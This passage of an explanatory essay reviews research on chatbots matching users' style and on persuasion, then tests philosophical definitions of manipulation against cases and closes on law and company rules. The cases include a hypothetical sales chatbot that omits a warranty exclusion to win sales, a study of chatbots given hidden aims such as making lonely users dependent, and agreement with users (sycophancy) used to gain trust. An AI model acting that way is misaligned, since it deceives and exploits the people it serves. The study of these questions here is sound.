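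Some of this closeness is an artefact of the method. The researchers limited replies to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would keep them near the length of the short lines in the film scripts and everyday dialogues. A model can also score well on a rare class of words by hardly using it. Most lines don't contain a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", so a model that leaves quantifiers out will usually match. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than the humans did, and used them about as often whether or not the previous line contained one.

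The models in this experiment were continuing other people's conversations. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins studied real conversations between ChatGPT and people who had agreed to share them. She sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and applied the turn-by-turn measure to both sides. For comparison, she scored two collections of English conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats. The English results were as follows.

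| | ChatGPT following its user | Users following ChatGPT | People in everyday dialogues | People asking for technical support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words (average) | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.012 |
| Nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.104 |

When a user had used a given class of function word, ChatGPT was on average about 7 percentage points more likely than usual to use it too, about twice the corresponding figure for users. ChatGPT's average was higher than users' in all eight languages, ranging from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian. Users' averages ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian.

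However, the comparison between ChatGPT and its users probably exaggerates the difference. ChatGPT's replies tend to be much longer than the messages they answer, so they contain most classes of function word most of the time, which pushes users' scores towards zero. Suppose each side is 20 percentage points more likely to use a feature when the other has just used it, and the feature appears in 80% of the chatbot's turns and 40% of the user's. The chatbot then scores 0.12 (0.6 × 0.2) and the user scores 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2), so the chatbot seems three times as accommodating even though both are equally responsive.

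Comparing ChatGPT with people talking to each other is more informative. In the technical support chats, an exchange of two messages averaged about 40 tokens, compared with more than 400 in the English ChatGPT conversations. Short messages often lack any given class of word, so the quirk should hardly lower the scores of people in those chats, yet their scores were only about a third of ChatGPT's. So ChatGPT seemed to follow its users more closely than people follow each other. Length could still explain part of the gap, because long messages may get long replies, and longer texts are more likely to contain any given class of word.

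The score for nouns is weaker evidence of style matching than its size suggests, because any good reply to a question about a contract will mention contracts. Function words are better evidence because a writer can usually answer the same question with more or fewer of them.

These transcripts come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old and made by the same company. They show that a widely used chatbot followed its users' wording closely, but current models may do so to a greater or lesser extent.

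A chatbot can follow a user's wording and still sound quite unlike the user. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 study of 148,484 conversations between people and AI in mainland China and Hong Kong, found that about 77% converged in meaning but about 57% diverged in linguistic style. It also found that the AI accommodated more than the users did. These findings may be compatible with the ChatGPT results because the turn-by-turn measure compares a chatbot only with its own usual behaviour. A chatbot that always writes long, formal paragraphs can add a few negations when its user does and still sound nothing like someone who types in fragments. The two studies also covered different users and used different measures, so other explanations are possible.

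### A habit of prediction

A chatbot might match its users because people rewarded this during training, or because it learned to predict text in which each line fits the one before. Comparing pretrained and instruction-tuned models helps distinguish these explanations.

*Do language models accommodate their users?* found that pretrained models generally matched their context more closely than instruction-tuned ones did, especially in the Gemma family. If models matched people in order to please them, matching should instead be weak after pretraining and grow in the later stages of training.

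The instruction-tuned models seem to have matched less because they had developed a style of their own. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model, for example, used conjunctions more often than either the human speakers or its pretrained counterpart. Where a person or a pretrained model might have just said "Thank you", it said "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" An assistant that tends to keep the conversation going will match a terse speaker less well, regardless of its general tendency to match.

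On most measures, the models, like the humans, also matched the earlier lines of the speaker they were writing for more closely than the other person's. This makes sense for a system continuing a document, since characters in a document keep their own voices, but it would be an odd way to win the other person's favor.

Models adapt their language even when they are talking to another model. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had copies of GPT-4o talk to each other about what makes a day good. They gave each copy a different way of speaking and checked whether it picked up grammatical structures from its partner. For a typical structure, the odds that the partner had used it earlier were about 22% higher within a conversation than across unrelated ones, compared with about 26% for people in recorded telephone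 calls. In a larger set of conversations between two of the copies, their grammar grew steadily more alike. Kandra and colleagues suggest that the model conditions its language on the conversation so far and can retain far more of the exact wording than a person can.

By contrast, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* found no consistent rise in ChatGPT's turn-by-turn scores over a conversation. A speaker who follows their partner equally closely at every turn can still sound more and more like them, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

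So the matching researchers have measured looks mostly like a by-product of prediction. One exception is that instruction-tuned models repeated names from the previous line more than people or pretrained models did. Later training may have encouraged this. The comparison also can't show what each stage of that training did, because a preference for matching could have grown while a stronger tendency to sound like an assistant hid it. These were also general-purpose models, and a company that trained a model on sales or thumbs-up ratings might get a different result.

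Users experience the matching in the same way whether it is a by-product of prediction or a deliberate tactic. If people trust a machine more when it sounds like them, either kind of matching could increase their trust.

### Do users like a chatbot that adapts its style?

The most direct test so far produced evidence against matching. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 Americans talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot kept to one style, described in its instructions as helpful, friendly and moderately formal. Before each reply to the rest, a program analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and instructed the chatbot how to adjust its style. If the user seemed informal and sociable, for instance, the program might tell it to be casual and friendly. Participants did not know which version they had.

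People who talked to the adaptive chatbot were less satisfied than those who talked to the fixed one, by 0.35 standard deviations, and found it less personal and less human. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, though the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.056). People also rated the fixed chatbot as more adaptive than the adaptive one, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74.

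Brandt and Wang suggest that a voice that keeps shifting seems incoherent, and that people bond more easily with a steady character. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence about matching than it first appears, because average language style matching scores did not differ between the two versions. Scores declined over time in conversations with the fixed chatbot, and the adaptive program only slowed this decline. The experiment therefore compared a steady style with a changing one at about the same overall level of matching. The fixed chatbot may already have matched users fairly well without being instructed to, as models tend to do.

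The statistical evidence is also fairly thin. The experiment had seven main outcomes, so a strict correction would require a threshold of 0.007, which the difference in satisfaction (p = 0.009) just misses. The result counts against the idea that hidden matching reliably charms people, but it is weak evidence that matching puts them off.

*Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026) describes another small experiment, which found no significant difference in trust or persuasion between chatbots that matched people's language and chatbots that avoided matching it.

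A chatbot can also win people over with a pleasant manner it uses with everyone. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, asked 470 people to imagine that they had lost their phone and documents in a foreign capital and had to find their embassy on a map. Some got directions from a friendly chatbot, some from a curt one, and some from written instructions. Both chatbots gave the same route one step at a time.

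People who used the friendly chatbot were 0.36 standard deviations more satisfied with the conversation than people who used the curt one, and more of them found the embassy (76% compared with 62%). But the friendly chatbot was also told to repeat directions when people seemed confused and to mention nearby landmarks, so some of its advantage may have come from better explanations rather than warmth. People with written instructions did best, perhaps because asking a chatbot for each step took unnecessary effort.

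The experiment also shows that satisfaction scores can be a poor measure of whether a chatbot helped. After the researchers accounted for the chatbot's style and users' habits, people who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than people who didn't. People who often used chatbots were more satisfied but less likely to succeed.

Ten-minute experiments can't show what happens as people get used to a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version could draw on their earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in, and a third had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization.

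Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information about themselves. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier long-term trial in which access to past chats did not make a chatbot more appealing, but did make people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool. Both trials varied what the chatbot knew, which would have changed what it talked about as well as how it sounded. They still suggest that familiarity alone can produce much of the closeness that designers might credit to personalization.

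### Sharing a personality and sharing an opinion

A chatbot can resemble its user in personality, which shows mainly in its style, or in opinion, which shows in what it says. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, varied the two independently. They had 1,000 people in Britain spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5. They told the model to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the topic under discussion. They had already measured each person's extroversion and opinion.

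People trusted a model more when it shared their opinion. The more someone favoured the motion, the more they trusted the model that argued for it (a correlation of 0.29) and the less they trusted the one that argued against it (−0.24). People also rated a model that shared their view as warmer and more competent.

Sharing a personality with the model did not increase users' trust. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted model about equally, and introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues speculate that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a model that was also reserved. This fits the older observation that people sometimes communicate better when their styles differ.

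*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) similarly distinguished a chatbot that adapts its stance to the user's from one that pays compliments. People felt less resistance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to be pushing them, when the chatbot adapted its stance. Compliments did not significantly affect resistance. People who felt less resistance also had more confidence in the chatbot's competence, but not more emotional trust in it.

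These results should worry anyone who measures a chatbot by how much people trust it, because the quickest way to raise trust may be to agree with the user. That is sycophancy, and it changes the substance of the conversation. Experiments on style therefore need to check that the chatbot's opinions have stayed the same. A friendlier chatbot may also disagree less, and researchers could then mistake the effect of its opinions for an effect of its tone.

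Eder and colleagues found that participants thought models that agreed with them were more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking to models that disagreed. Part of this difference could be a statistical effect, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, which here would count as movement towards a model that disagreed. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so the size of this effect is unknown. Even so, the result makes it risky to treat ratings of persuasiveness as evidence that people changed their minds.

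### Tailored arguments

Most research on personalized persuasion concerns arguments. A chatbot used to persuade a nurse to support a tax could tailor its argument by pointing out that the money would go to hospitals, or it could match the nurse's style by using similar turns of phrase. Tailoring an argument changes which facts and reasons the listener hears. It could work because those reasons matter more to that person, so evidence that it persuades people is not evidence that matching their style does.

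Early results suggested that adapting messages to people makes them a good deal more persuasive. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Matz and colleagues found in four studies with 1,788 participants that messages ChatGPT had adapted to people were significantly more influential than unadapted ones. Some of the adapted messages matched people's personalities in language and others in content, so the results mix the two kinds of adaptation.

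The best-known result comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, first reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had basic information about the participant, such as age and education. In the published version (2025), which had 900 participants, GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of increasing people's agreement than a human opponent without it.

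The 81.2% increase in odds means odds of 1.812 to 1, or a probability of 64.4% (1.812/2.812), which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* also reports. If GPT-4 and a human were equally persuasive, the probability would be 50%. The increase does not mean that 81% more people changed their minds.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because it sets GPT-4 with personal information against humans without it. Measuring what the information added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 without personal information also did better than humans, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.31). This suggests that personalization helped, but not by how much. Two true effects can be close in size even when only one of the results is significant.

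*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, isolated the effect far better. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers personalized the models in three ways: they put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included this information, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The last two methods also used nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and political views.

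On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No personalization method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Some kinds of training also added much more than personalization.

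I would not conclude from this that adapting to the listener hardly matters.

Even the models without personal data could read what people wrote during the conversation and answer their objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may have come from responding to the individual. The 0.43-point figure measures what a profile adds when the chatbot is already responding to the user.

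This may also help explain why Matz and colleagues found a clearer benefit. Their participants read fixed messages, which can be adapted to a reader only through personalization. But there are few studies to compare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalized a model's persuasion.

Later work on fixed messages has had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A system that guesses at someone's identity may therefore lose more than it gains, and an experiment that compares correct personalization only with incorrect personalization will overstate the benefit of personalization.

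### Adapting tone to a listener's body

One recent experiment comes closer to testing whether an adapted tone changes minds. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo in a virtual reality headset. The chatbot argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, it received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning this. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

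Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than the one without sensing, and their opinions moved further. Over all four conversations, participants shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. The difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after the researchers told participants about the sensing. However, the researchers always told them at the same stage of the session, so the difference may have shrunk because participants were tired or had become used to the chatbot.

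These effects are large compared with most in this field, but with only 24 participants they are also very uncertain. The estimated extra movement in opinion was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07. The experiment also doesn't show that the chatbot read people correctly. Turning sensing off removed both the data and the instructions to adapt, and the chatbot's style changed in other ways. On average, 92% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark with sensing off, compared with 68% with sensing on. People may have been responding to a more assertive chatbot rather than to its use of their heart data.

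A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions but someone else's heart rate, much as *Digital chameleons* replayed another participant's head movements. If people were persuaded just as easily, the benefit would have come from the chatbot's general manner. If they were persuaded less easily, that would be good evidence that fitting the tone to the individual matters.

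## When does adapting to a listener count as manipulation?

A style's effect on a listener doesn't settle whether the speaker has manipulated them. A doctor's plain words may completely change a patient's mind without manipulating her. A salesman who puts on an accent may be trying to manipulate a customer even if the customer takes no notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in March 2026) also separates what manipulation is from when it is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find out where she has put a bomb may well be manipulating her, but most people would think he was right to do so.

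Five cases help to compare the definitions:

- A doctor says "high blood pressure" instead of "hypertension" so that her patient will understand what a tablet does and what it risks.
- A waitress repeats orders word for word because, as in van Baaren's restaurant experiments, it brings her larger tips.
- A police officer with no grounds to search a car picks up the driver's slang, hoping that a driver who feels at ease will agree to a search. He says nothing false, and the driver may refuse.
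- A sales agent, in this case a chatbot that a shop has trained with a reward for each sale, offers phone warranties. It answers customers in their own idiom and leaves out the fact that the warranty excludes water damage.
- An echoing model picks up its users' turns of phrase only because it learned to continue text. Nobody rewarded it for users' reactions, and it gives everyone the same facts.

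### Influence that gets around reason

Rational persuasion gives people reasons, so manipulation might be influence that bypasses their reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

If manipulation has to bypass deliberation altogether, matching someone's style will almost never qualify, and neither will flattery or a guilt trip. The stock example of bypassing deliberation is a subliminal advert that makes people want a drink without their ever thinking about it, though real subliminal adverts almost certainly have no such power. None of the five cases comes close to bypassing deliberation. The driver, for example, hears the officer's request, considers it and says yes.

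A looser definition would count any influence that isn't rational as manipulation, including all influence that works through being liked. But it would also include dressing up for a job interview, since an employer learns very little from one good suit about what the candidate is like on other days. Picking up some of the interviewer's vocabulary seems about as innocent as wearing the suit.

Several philosophers have replied that manipulation makes a person's thinking worse without stopping it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is intentionally using nonrational means that harm the target's deliberation. Massimo Renzo describes it as interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This view fits the officer well, because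 the driver ought to be deciding whether he wants a stranger to search his car, and the friendly slang gives him something else to base that decision on.

The definition is hard to apply because we must first decide which reasons are good ones. In the tipping example, that depends on what tips are for. A customer who leaves more because the waitress seemed warm has responded to a bad reason if a tip is only payment for quick and accurate service, but to a good reason if it is also a way to thank someone for being pleasant.

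### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They object to it because people who don't know that someone is trying to sway them can't allow for it when deciding whether to resist or go along, and so lose part of the authorship of their own decision. Manipulators usually do this by exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness or a common bias in judgement. Susser and his colleagues also require the influence to be intentional, because many influences go unnoticed without anyone having planned it.

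When an officer uses slang to match a driver's style, the driver hears the slang but may not know that the officer talks quite differently to his colleagues, or why he has changed. Whether the reason for a style is hidden depends on what people normally assume. A patient who hears simple words will correctly assume that the doctor wants her to understand, but a customer who hears her order repeated may be wrong to assume that the waitress is checking it.

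The obvious objection is that some manipulation happens in the open. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) collects examples from other philosophers and adds some of his own. In one, a father tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that she will miss a promotion.

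Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden to count, a target who notices it stops it from being manipulation at all. On that view, the officer would manipulate a trusting driver but not a suspicious one, even if he did the same thing to both. Klenk thinks this puts too much weight on the victim's reaction and encourages governments to teach the public to be more alert when they should be restraining the manipulators.

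Susser and his colleagues answer each point. They argue that someone who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in to it has simply acted on a bad reason if she could have resisted, and has been coerced if she couldn't. For the suspicious driver, they suggest judging a practice by whether a reasonable person would expect it to manipulate people, so an officer's tactic can be manipulative even when it fails. Their answer about the driver seems right, but the one about the guilt trip is less convincing, because "coercion" is too strong a word for what the father did and "a bad reason" understates his role.

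### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

A different approach looks at the state of mind the influencer is trying to produce. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings.

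This definition covers much more than lying. Noggle includes charities that deliberately leave out relevant information about how much of each donation goes on overheads. He also includes some uses of the truth. In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off. The reminder is accurate, but Jack wants to make her anxious so that he can bully her into agreeing.

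The same technique can be harmless when it moves a listener's emotions towards where the speaker thinks they should be. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is offering a kind of counsel. Likewise, adapting your style so that a listener likes you isn't always manipulative. A doctor who slips into her patient's dialect to calm a fear she believes is groundless is doing the same thing as the person describing the children. If she does it so that the patient will stop asking about side effects, she is moving the patient's emotions away from where she thinks they should be.

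Noggle judges the ideal settings by the influencer's own beliefs, just as people judge lying by the speaker's beliefs. A man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying. Likewise, an advertiser who believes his own claims isn't manipulating anyone. Some readers found this hard to accept, and Noggle replied that the advertiser may still deserve criticism for something other than manipulation. He also thought manipulators should be able to tell when they are manipulating, since there is little point in forbidding people to do something they can't recognize.

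Pressure is a more serious problem for this account. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats the food he has cooked. He seems to be manipulating her, but it is hard to say which of her beliefs, desires or emotions he has made faulty. Noggle replied in a 2025 book that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which would make trickery and pressure both ways to induce a mistake. But some people who give in to such a threat may not be making a mistake, and Noggle's encyclopedia entry leaves open whether other philosophers will accept his idea.

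### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators don't need to want anyone to go wrong. They want a result and use whatever gets it. In his 2021 definition, a person manipulates someone by doing two things:

1. aiming to get them to do, think or feel something by some method;
2. disregarding whether that method reveals to them any reasons they might have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

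Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The waitress fits the definition because she repeats orders because it pays, and would hum instead if that paid better. The doctor chose her words to help the patient see the case for and against the tablet, and would have chosen others if these had confused him, so she doesn't fit it. But Klenk doesn't require influencers to be altruists to avoid manipulation. A marketer can put up a poster that sets out the real benefits of a medicine without caring what happens to every reader.

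A natural objection is that this makes nearly everyone a manipulator, including parents who distract a toddler and couples who flirt. Klenk accepts much of this objection. He uses "manipulation" as a neutral word and thinks manipulating someone is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion. A couple on a date may not owe each other reasons, but an officer who asks a driver to give up a legal protection probably owes the driver reasons.

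Klenk's account also implies that someone can manipulate people by telling them the truth. He imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because she thinks good arguments will win. He counts her as a manipulator. A shop assistant who explained every exclusion in a warranty only because honesty sells would be one too, even though her customers were well informed. Most people would probably call the assistant cynical rather than manipulative.

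Klenk could reply that the shop assistant's honesty is unreliable, because she would drop it as soon as it stopped bringing in sales. This worry may be far-fetched for a human assistant, who also has habits and a conscience, but it is a practical concern for a chatbot that a shop regularly retrains on its sales figures.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

These accounts assume that the manipulator has a mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use four concepts to examine what could replace that assumption when an AI system influences people in ways its designers didn't intend.

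A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues recommend looking for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which maps how a system's decisions affect other things and, through them, its reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its decisions through that thing to the reward. For the sales agent, one such path is:

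style of the reply → how close the customer feels → purchase → reward

The echoing model learned from text that people had already written, so its path was different:

predicted word → match with the word that came next → training score

On this path, the model's score did not depend on anyone reading or reacting to its predictions, so the model was not rewarded for making readers like it.

An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee that a system will do so, since it may have too little data or capacity to learn how. A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive. For example, a model that learned to continue novels can talk like a fictional swindler when the conversation starts to resemble such a story. Carroll and colleagues therefore think investigators need to examine the whole training setup, including the data, as well as the reward.

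Under one definition, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate a system that reliably does something because of its result from one that does it by accident. Other existing definitions are hard to apply to language models. For example, one counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, given the system's own goals and picture of the world. But a language model's picture of the world is encoded in billions of numbers, and researchers can't simply read it off.

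Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to say what they need to know. A customer may know that she is talking to a chatbot but not that it adapts its style, or know that it adapts but not that the shop rewarded it for sales. Asking people what they noticed is unreliable, partly because the question may give them the idea. Letting users choose how a system adapts can make the adaptation less covert. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, suggest that the potential for manipulation depends partly on whether the user or the robot controls changes in the robot's behaviour. Someone who has told a chatbot to use slang knows why it is using slang, but not what information it might be leaving out.

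Harm seems the most important of the four concepts, but it is also the most contested. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition means comparing the customer's situation with an alternative, which could be silence from the chatbot, a formal reply that left out the same drawback, or a full explanation. These comparisons lead to different answers, and even the right one may show no harm if the customer happens to break her phone on dry land and the warranty pays out.

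People also disagree about which changes are bad for someone. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people's goals are themselves open to influence, so it is hard in principle to distinguish counsel from manipulation. Experimenters can avoid this problem by treating harm as a separate variable. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave some chatbots a harmful hidden aim, such as making lonely users more dependent on them, and gave others a hidden aim that was good for the user. Under this design, a chatbot can manipulate a user for the user's own benefit, as a paternalistic friend might.

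### Selected for its effect but intended by nobody

A way of speaking can be there because it works on people, even if nobody intended that. A hoverfly doesn't intend birds to mistake it for a wasp, but it has stripes because birds made that mistake with its ancestors. The sales agent's slang could similarly be outcome-optimized, even if the chatbot has no thoughts about customers' feelings and the shop never considered slang.

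Carroll and colleagues cite one definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a shop's chatbot uses slang, and customers come to find the slang embarrassing, so sales fall. If the chatbot merely follows habits it acquired in training, it will keep using slang and so doesn't meet the definition. If the shop retrains it on the new sales figures, the slang will disappear, so the chatbot and its training process together meet the definition. In that case, the responsiveness that makes the behaviour look purposeful lies in the training.

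More capable models complicate this because they can also reason during a conversation about what will persuade a particular customer. A model that did so would come much closer to having intent in the ordinary sense, regardless of what its training had rewarded.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle sets out possible responses to the problem of AI systems that influence people without intending to. Philosophers could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that such systems don't manipulate anyone. He expects many people to dislike both options. Philosophers could instead say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or they could look for a lack of concern about how the influence works, either in the system itself or in designers who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation.

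In the sales agent's case, it seems most useful to look at the designers. Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator needs only to aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. The shop wanted sales, chose to reward the chatbot only for sales, and could have checked what it was leaving out. The shop therefore meets Baron's standard even if nobody there ever thought about slang or water damage.

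The echoing model's developers did nothing comparable, but a shop that later adopts the model could. Suppose the shop tries several models trained only on text and keeps the echoing one because it sells the most warranties. The model hasn't changed, but the shop is now using its style because of its effect on customers. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that when a company repeatedly retrains and adjusts a recommender system, the process can favour whatever is most profitable, even if the training objective itself looks harmless.

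### How the accounts judge the five cases

The verdicts below use the version of the first account on which manipulation makes a person's thinking worse.

| | Gets around reason | Hidden influence | Faulty states (Noggle) | Carelessness (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | No | No | No | No |
| Waitress | Depends on what tips are for | Yes | Only if she thinks the extra warmth is undeserved | Yes |
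| Officer | Yes | Yes, unless drivers could easily see through it | Yes, unless he thinks the driver is needlessly wary | Yes |
| Sales agent | Yes, if intent isn't required | Yes, if the shop's aim counts as intent | No, though a human who did it knowingly would be manipulating | Yes, if training for sales counts as aiming at them |
| Echoing model | Only if intent isn't required and the echo clouds users' judgement | No | No | No |

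The accounts disagree about the waitress because they use different criteria. Klenk asks why she chose the method, Susser and his colleagues ask what her customers could have known, and Noggle asks what she thinks they ought to feel. The stakes are low, since a customer loses a little money at most and may have enjoyed the meal more. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation isn't typically bad, because so much of it makes social life go smoothly, and the waitress is a good example of this. A definition that counts her as a manipulator can still be useful, as long as nobody treats the label as a judgment of her character.

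The accounts mostly agree about the officer, but they might not if he told the driver, "I'm talking like this so that you'll let me search the car." His influence would no longer be hidden, but he would still be careless about the driver's reasons and still be hoping that rapport would count for more than it should. Few drivers would be won over after hearing that, which is a good reason to treat secrecy as a warning sign even if it isn't essential to manipulation.

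The sales chatbot uses slang and also leaves out the warranty's exclusion for water damage. The omission would mislead customers in any style, and it is why the case looks so clear. If the chatbot mentioned the exclusion and kept the slang, the slang would still count as manipulation on Klenk's account, because the shop's training would still have selected it for its effect on sales. On the account based on harm to people's thinking, the answer would depend on whether the slang helped customers understand the warranty or merely made them like the chatbot. The accounts therefore disagree most when a style is selected for its effect but the content is honest, which is the hardest case for anyone who wants to train a helpful chatbot.

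Under Klenk's definition, the echoing model is barely manipulative, although its users may trust it just as much as the sales agent's customers trust the agent, and for equally poor reasons. Klenk points out that the definition explains what it is to act manipulatively, not what it is to be manipulated. Nobody has wronged a user who trusts a model because it happens to sound like him, but his reason is still a bad one, and a developer who learns of this has a problem to fix.

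Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, people can ask which feature of an influence prompted the complaint without first agreeing on a definition of manipulation. In the officer's case, it is the use of rapport to obtain consent. In the sales agent's case, it is the omission of an exclusion, together with a reward that made the omission profitable. These features are easier to investigate than whether the influence was manipulative.

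### Working rules

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, but legislators and AI companies have had to write rules anyway. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

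The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers techniques with the objective "or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, which partly removes the need to show intent, although the word "purposefully" suggests that intent still matters. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if no human meant it to. The Commission also says that lawful persuasion falls outside the ban when it is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

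The requirement of significant harm greatly narrows the ban. Buying one unnecessary phone warranty probably doesn't harm someone enough for Article 5 to apply, but a chatbot that used the same methods to sell ruinous loans might well fall under it. The EU's older consumer law fits the warranty case better because it forbids traders, whether they use slang or formal prose, to leave out material information that customers need for an informed decision.

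Other areas of law also differ on whether they require intent. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in Britain. They also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who says that most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent, though courts still treat it as key evidence. She also thinks that courts' usual test of how a reasonable person would understand an advert makes little sense when a company has written the advert for one person at one moment. A chatbot that adjusts its style to each customer raises the same problem in every conversation.

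The companies' own rules have no threshold of significant harm. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, told the assistant not to steer users toward its own agenda and listed concealing relevant facts as one way of steering. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness is the foundation, and models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. A customer's request for slang is such a signal, but if she only writes in slang herself, she has not clearly asked for it, and honesty and human agency matter more in deciding whether to match her.

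The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, combines several of the philosophers' ideas. Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, a rule close to Noggle's idea of ideal settings. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

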